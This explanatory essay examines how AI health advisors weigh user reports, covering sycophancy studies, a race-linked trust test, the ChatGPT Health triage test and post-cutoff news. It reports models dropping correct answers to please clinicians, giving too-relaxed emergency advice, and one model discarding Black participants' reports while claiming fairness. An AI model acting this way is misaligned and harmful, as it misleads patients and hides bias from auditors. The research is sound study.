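A doctor who persuades GPT-4o to agree gains no evidence of being right. If a doctor starts with a 50% chance of being right, agreement from GPT-5 with more reasoning raises it to about 80%. But that model also rejected most of the correct arguments, so its disagreement is only weak evidence that the doctor is wrong. These estimates are rough, because the cases a model first gets wrong are probably harder than the ones it gets right. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be better at telling correct arguments from incorrect ones.

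Doctors can avoid much of the problem by asking the model before telling it what they think. Otherwise they risk counting their own opinion twice, because the model may repeat it. Lopez and colleagues recommend this order for models that agree too readily. They also found that a short admission from the clinician, along the lines of "I am not confident in my reasoning", helped three models recover most or all of the accuracy they had lost to bad notes, while keeping the benefit of good notes. A model should defer less to a hesitant opinion because it is weaker evidence than a firm one.

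Giving reasons had less predictable effects. GPT-5 changed its correct answer more often when a wrong claim came with reasons (46%) than when it was only asserted (17%). Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the reverse pattern, changing its correct answer 43% of the time with reasons and 74% without. The second pattern is worrying because a bare assertion gives a model nothing to check.

### What a user's report is worth

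An advisor that can't examine anyone depends on what people tell it. It can treat each report as a test result with its own likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio of a report = chance that an ill person would make it ÷ chance that a healthy person would make it

This differs from the likelihood ratio of the symptom, because some people report symptoms they don't have. In the Canadian charts of dizzy patients, doctors recorded slurred speech in 21.2% of those with a serious cause and 1.1% of the others. Suppose that 90% of chatbot users with slurred speech would say so when asked, and that some without it would mistakenly say yes. Starting from the 2.3% risk in those charts:

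| Users without slurred speech who report it | Likelihood ratio of the report | Risk of a serious cause |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 18 | 29% |
| 1% | 10 | 19% |
| 5% | 4 | 8% |

Nearly all healthy users lack slurred speech, so even a 5% rate of false reports produces about five mistaken reports for every true one among them. False reports most weaken the evidence that would otherwise be strongest. Even so, the report in the last row more than triples the user's estimated risk, so an advisor that dismissed it as "only self-reported" would be making a serious mistake.

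A follow-up question such as "Has anyone else noticed it?" or "Can you say a long sentence aloud?" should rule out some of the mistaken reports, which can restore much of the lost strength of a user's report as evidence. If few people mention slurred speech without being asked, a message that doesn't mention it is almost no evidence that the user's speech is normal.

People also make false reports deliberately, more often when they gain something from them. A user who invents chest pain gets little from a chatbot except advice to call an ambulance, but one who falsely claims to be a nurse may get information about drug doses that the chatbot would otherwise withhold. If 60% of nurses who ask about doses mention their job, and 5% of other people who ask pretend to be nurses, the claim has a likelihood ratio of 12. If more people learn that the claim works and 30% pretend, the ratio drops to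 2.

### Reports that models set aside

A model might give different weight to the same report depending on who makes it. In *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026) tested this with a game similar to Edwards's bags of poker chips. One urn contains mostly red chips and the other mostly blue. The model sees one chip from the chosen urn, then another participant draws a chip and reports its colour. The participant tells the truth 80% of the time, but the model has to estimate this rate.

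Let *p* be the share of red chips in the mostly red urn, which is also the share of blue chips in the other, and let *q* be the chance that the participant tells the truth. A report of a red chip then has this likelihood ratio in favour of the mostly red urn:

[*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)] ÷ [(1 − *p*)*q* + *p*(1 − *q*)]

The first term in the numerator covers a true report of a red chip, and the second covers a false report of a blue one. If *p* is 75%, a red chip that the model observes directly has a ratio of 3, while a report of a red chip from someone who is truthful 80% of the time has a ratio of 1.9. If *q* is 50%, the ratio is 1 and the report provides no evidence about the chip's color.

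The models often chose exactly 50% and almost never a number just above it, so they seemed either to assess the participant or to discard the report. One OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna at high reasoning effort, discarded 46% of reports from participants described as Black and 9% from those described as white. When it did assess participants, it trusted the Black participants slightly more (85% against 81%), so an audit of only those cases would have found no prejudice against them.

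The model's explanations often mentioned fairness. It would write that it wasn't using the participant's race, then give the participant's report no weight. But treating a stranger's report as 50% reliable isn't neutral, because it assumes the person is no more likely to tell the truth than to say the opposite. The fair response is to ignore the participant's race but still give weight to the report.

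Other models behaved differently. GPT-5.6 Terra discarded reports from white participants slightly more often than those from Black participants. Claude Opus 5 never discarded a report and trusted Black participants a little more, while Claude Haiku 4.5 discarded about three-quarters of reports from both groups. The gap is therefore a fault of particular models and shouldn't be expected in every advisor. The game is also artificial. Every participant added that they weren't sure how much their chip revealed, which may have encouraged models to discard the report, whereas a patient who says "my arm has gone weak" gives a model much more information.

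Two remedies failed. When Arnold and colleagues warned Luna, at low reasoning effort, that reports weren't always accurate, the share it discarded rose from 34% to 72% for Black participants and from 13% to 37% for white participants. Telling it to treat the description as irrelevant made it discard most reports regardless of race. Feedback worked better. The researchers had models play 12 rounds with the same participant, scored their estimates and revealed after each round whether the report had been true. By the last rounds, the racial gap in trust was below 2 percentage points in four of the five setups they tested.

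An AI advisor seldom learns whether a patient's report was true, so this remedy is hard to copy. A clinic could apply it by comparing what patients told the advisor with what doctors later found.

### The ChatGPT Health test

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested it on 60 written cases in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). They varied the patient's race and sex, added obstacles such as a lack of insurance, and sometimes added a friend or relative who played down the symptoms. This gave 16 versions of each case and 960 replies. The service had to recommend staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24–48 hours, or going to an emergency department immediately.

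In 33 of 64 replies about clear emergencies (52%), ChatGPT Health recommended waiting 24–48 hours. This headline figure comes from only four cases about two illnesses: a severe asthma attack, which accounted for 28 of the 33 errors, and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. In a separate check on four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, the service made no such errors in 128 replies.

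The failures look like a base rate overriding individual evidence. In the asthma case, ChatGPT Health identified a raised carbon dioxide level as an early sign of poor breathing, but then treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. Most people with asthma who can speak in full sentences are probably in no immediate danger, but a patient whose carbon dioxide is rising after four doses from a rescue inhaler belongs to a different group.

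Comments from friends and relatives who played down the symptoms also affected the advice, though less than the published odds ratio of 11.7 suggests. That figure covers only borderline cases, where two levels of urgency were reasonable, and comes from a statistical model that allows for differences between cases. The advice changed in 32 of 240 replies with such a comment and 8 of 240 without one, which gives a simple odds ratio of about 4.5. Only 21 of the 40 changes were towards less urgent care. The test therefore shows that these comments made the advice less stable, but gives only weak evidence that they shifted it in one direction.

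A friend's reassurance should count as some evidence that nothing is wrong, since friends are probably more likely to say "it's nothing" when it is nothing. But its likelihood ratio must be close to 1 unless the friend has examined the patient or knows about such illnesses, and the reassurance certainly shouldn't outweigh a blood test.

Irrelevant facts also caused a failure. In one test case, a 27-year-old described suicidal thoughts, and ChatGPT Health displayed a link to a crisis line in all 16 versions. When the researchers added normal results from routine blood tests, the link disappeared in all 16, even though such results are almost no help in judging whether someone with suicidal thoughts is safe.

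Ramaswamy and colleagues found no significant effect of race or sex. The service gave advice that wasn't urgent enough to 17.0% of Black patients and 14.3% of white patients, but the data are compatible with an error rate for Black patients anywhere from 8 percentage points lower than for white patients to 14 points higher.

### How much depended on the form of the answer

The researchers had made ChatGPT Health answer with a letter from A to D and told it not to ask questions. According to Pulse, a magazine for British doctors, OpenAI responded that this didn't reflect how people usually use the service. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) is the current version of a more detailed reply that first appeared in March 2026 and has changed substantially since.

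The March version used new cases about similar illnesses. On an asthma case, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 attempts when it had to pick a lettered option, but in all 25 when it could answer freely. Gemini 3.1 Pro's count rose from 0 to 25, while two Claude models were right every time in both formats. The researchers took this as evidence that the models would perform better in natural conversation.

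They have now withdrawn that general claim, because a second experiment with the original 60 cases pointed the other way. Six models answered in four formats, and on the four emergency cases behind the 52% figure, they gave advice that scored as too relaxed at these rates:

| | Answer with a letter | Answer freely |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 17% | 35% |
| Reworded as a patient might write | 21% | 50% |

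Free answers scored worse, but the scores are misleading. Every "error" in the free answers to the reworded messages was scored as advice to see a doctor within 24–48 hours, when the models had usually advised being seen the same day. For the patient with diabetes, they typically recommended checking glucose and ketones (the acids that build up) at once, and going to an emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't measure them. The four-letter scoring system couldn't record conditional advice like this. About 60% of all free answers to these messages were conditional, and 37% included a question for the patient.

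Fraile Navarro and colleagues didn't test ChatGPT Health itself, so they can't show that its 52% was an artefact, but they did show that the rate depends heavily on the format. The ban on questions is a more basic flaw than the letters. The researchers found no large effect from lifting the ban alone, but letting a model ask questions does little good in a test where nobody answers them.

However, models may not do better in real conversations. In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji describes a 2026 trial by Bean and colleagues in which models gave accurate advice on complete written cases but did far worse when members of the public supplied the facts. People left out details or misunderstood the answers. Newer models still miss some emergencies. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports on 50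 high-risk answers about breathing problems from each model. The advice wasn't urgent enough in 8% of answers from ChatGPT-5.5, 16% from Gemini 3.5 Flash and 22% from Grok 4.1.

### Answering, asking and referring

An advisor that is unsure about a user can give the usual answer, refer the person to someone better placed to judge, ask a question, or describe both the usual case and the exception. To compare these options, suppose that 1,000 people send the same message and 50 of them have an emergency. Suppose also that a missed emergency does 9 units of harm and a needless hospital visit does 1.

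One warning sign distinguishes emergencies from other cases fairly well. When the advisor asks about it, 90% of people with an emergency say they have it, as do 20% of the others. But a fifth of users don't reply when asked a question. If the advisor instead describes the sign and lets users judge for themselves, only 70% of those with an emergency recognise it, and 20% of the others still think they have it.

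| Reply | Emergencies missed | Needless visits | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This is probably nothing serious" | 50 | 0 | 450 |
| "Go to hospital now" | 0 | 950 | 950 |
| Ask about the sign, then advise | 14 | 152 | 278 |
| Give the usual case and the exception | 15 | 190 | 325 |
| Give both, and also ask | 7 | 190 | 253 |

The last reply works best because it helps even people who leave after one message. It can take only three seconds to read: "This is usually a virus, but go to hospital if you can't keep fluids down. Can you drink normally?" It is also close to what the models did when Fraile Navarro and colleagues let them answer freely.

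If more than about 47% of these people had an emergency, the advisor should refer them without asking the question, because even a "no" would leave the risk above the 10% threshold and asking would only cause delay. It should also refer when getting the missing information requires a physical examination or equipment, as with the eye examination for a dizzy patient. It should give only the usual answer when the exception is so rare and harmless that mentioning it would mostly cause worry. A model's stated confidence is a poor guide to which of these situations applies, since chatbots express high confidence nearly all the time.

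A list of exceptions has to be short, because ten warnings in every reply make the one that applies easy to miss. The advisor should include only exceptions that are both reasonably likely in this person and serious enough to change what they do.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

In the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic notes that Claude usually can't verify who is writing. It suggests that Claude imagine everyone who might plausibly send a message and consider which way of responding would be best overall. Some requests may be so dangerous that Claude should refuse them even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer, while others may be fine to answer even if most senders have bad intentions, because they could do little harm with the answer.

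Anthropic presents this method mainly as a way to deal with misuse, but it also works for ordinary advice. It treats everyone who sends the same message as the reference class, and it doesn't favour the majority. In the example, 95% of senders are fine, but the best reply is largely meant for the other 5% because their losses are so much greater.

The method could still fail an unusual user if a model imagined the people who send a typical message instead of those who would send this one. Many people might write "I'm 35 and dizzy." Those who would add "and my neck has hurt since a car accident on Monday" are a much smaller group with a much higher risk of a torn artery, so a reply that suits the first message may be dangerous for them. The model should adjust the group it imagines for each relevant detail.

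Anthropic also lets Claude give weight to claims it can't check. For example, good evidence that a user is a doctor can justify a fuller answer about maximum doses, though Claude should remember that people sometimes pose as doctors. In effect, Claude gives the claim a likelihood ratio, which should depend on what Claude would provide if it accepted the claim.

OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, relies more on conversation. In the 2025 versions, OpenAI asks models to assume good intentions by default, and to weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of asking for more information. On medical and legal questions, it wants them to give useful information, be open about their limits and suggest a professional where appropriate. The advice about asking questions suits unusual users well, provided that models that recommend seeing a doctor also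 say how soon to go.

### News from after the training data

The same reasoning applies when a user knows about an event from after a model's training data ended. Suppose a user mentions that a country's prime minister has resigned. The model has no internet access, and its data, which end a year earlier, show the prime minister firmly in office.

If a user says the prime minister has resigned since the model's training cutoff, the fact that the model has no record of the resignation is not evidence against the user. The model would have no record whether or not the resignation had happened, so the missing record has a likelihood ratio of 1. The model's prior should also account for the time since the cutoff. If prime ministers leave office about once every four years, there is a 22% chance that this one has left within a year of the cutoff.

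Suppose half of the users who bring up the prime minister would mention a resignation if it had happened, and 1% would mention one if it hadn't. The user's report then has a likelihood ratio of 50, which raises the probability of a resignation from 22% to about 93%. A model that still names the old prime minister is giving an outdated base rate more weight than the user's strong evidence.

More surprising news needs stronger evidence, but not as much as it first seems. Richard Price, the minister who published Bayes's work on probability, made a similar point about lotteries in the 18th century. Any particular winning number is extremely unlikely, yet people reasonably believe a newspaper that prints it, because a mistaken newspaper could have printed any of thousands of other numbers. Suppose an event has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. If it happens, one user in 100 will mention it, and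 if it doesn't, only one in 100,000 will invent that exact story. A user's report of it then has a likelihood ratio of 1,000, which makes the event about as likely as not. Reports of celebrity deaths and other popular subjects for hoaxes deserve more suspicion, because many people invent or repeat the same false story.

In a system prompt published in 2025, Anthropic told Claude Opus 4 neither to agree with nor to deny claims about events after its training data, since it couldn't verify them without a search tool. That is a sensible rule for what the model should assert, but using it to decide what to believe would repeat the mistake of the models that gave every stranger's report a reliability of 50%.

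How much checking the claim needs depends on what the user wants to do. If the user wants help with a letter to the new prime minister, the model can write it and mention that it can't confirm the name. If the user plans to bet their savings on the resignation, the model should tell them to check the news first. If someone says the manufacturer recalled their car last week because of faulty brakes, the model can, without assuming the claim is true, suggest that they leave the car parked and look up its identification number on the manufacturer's website.
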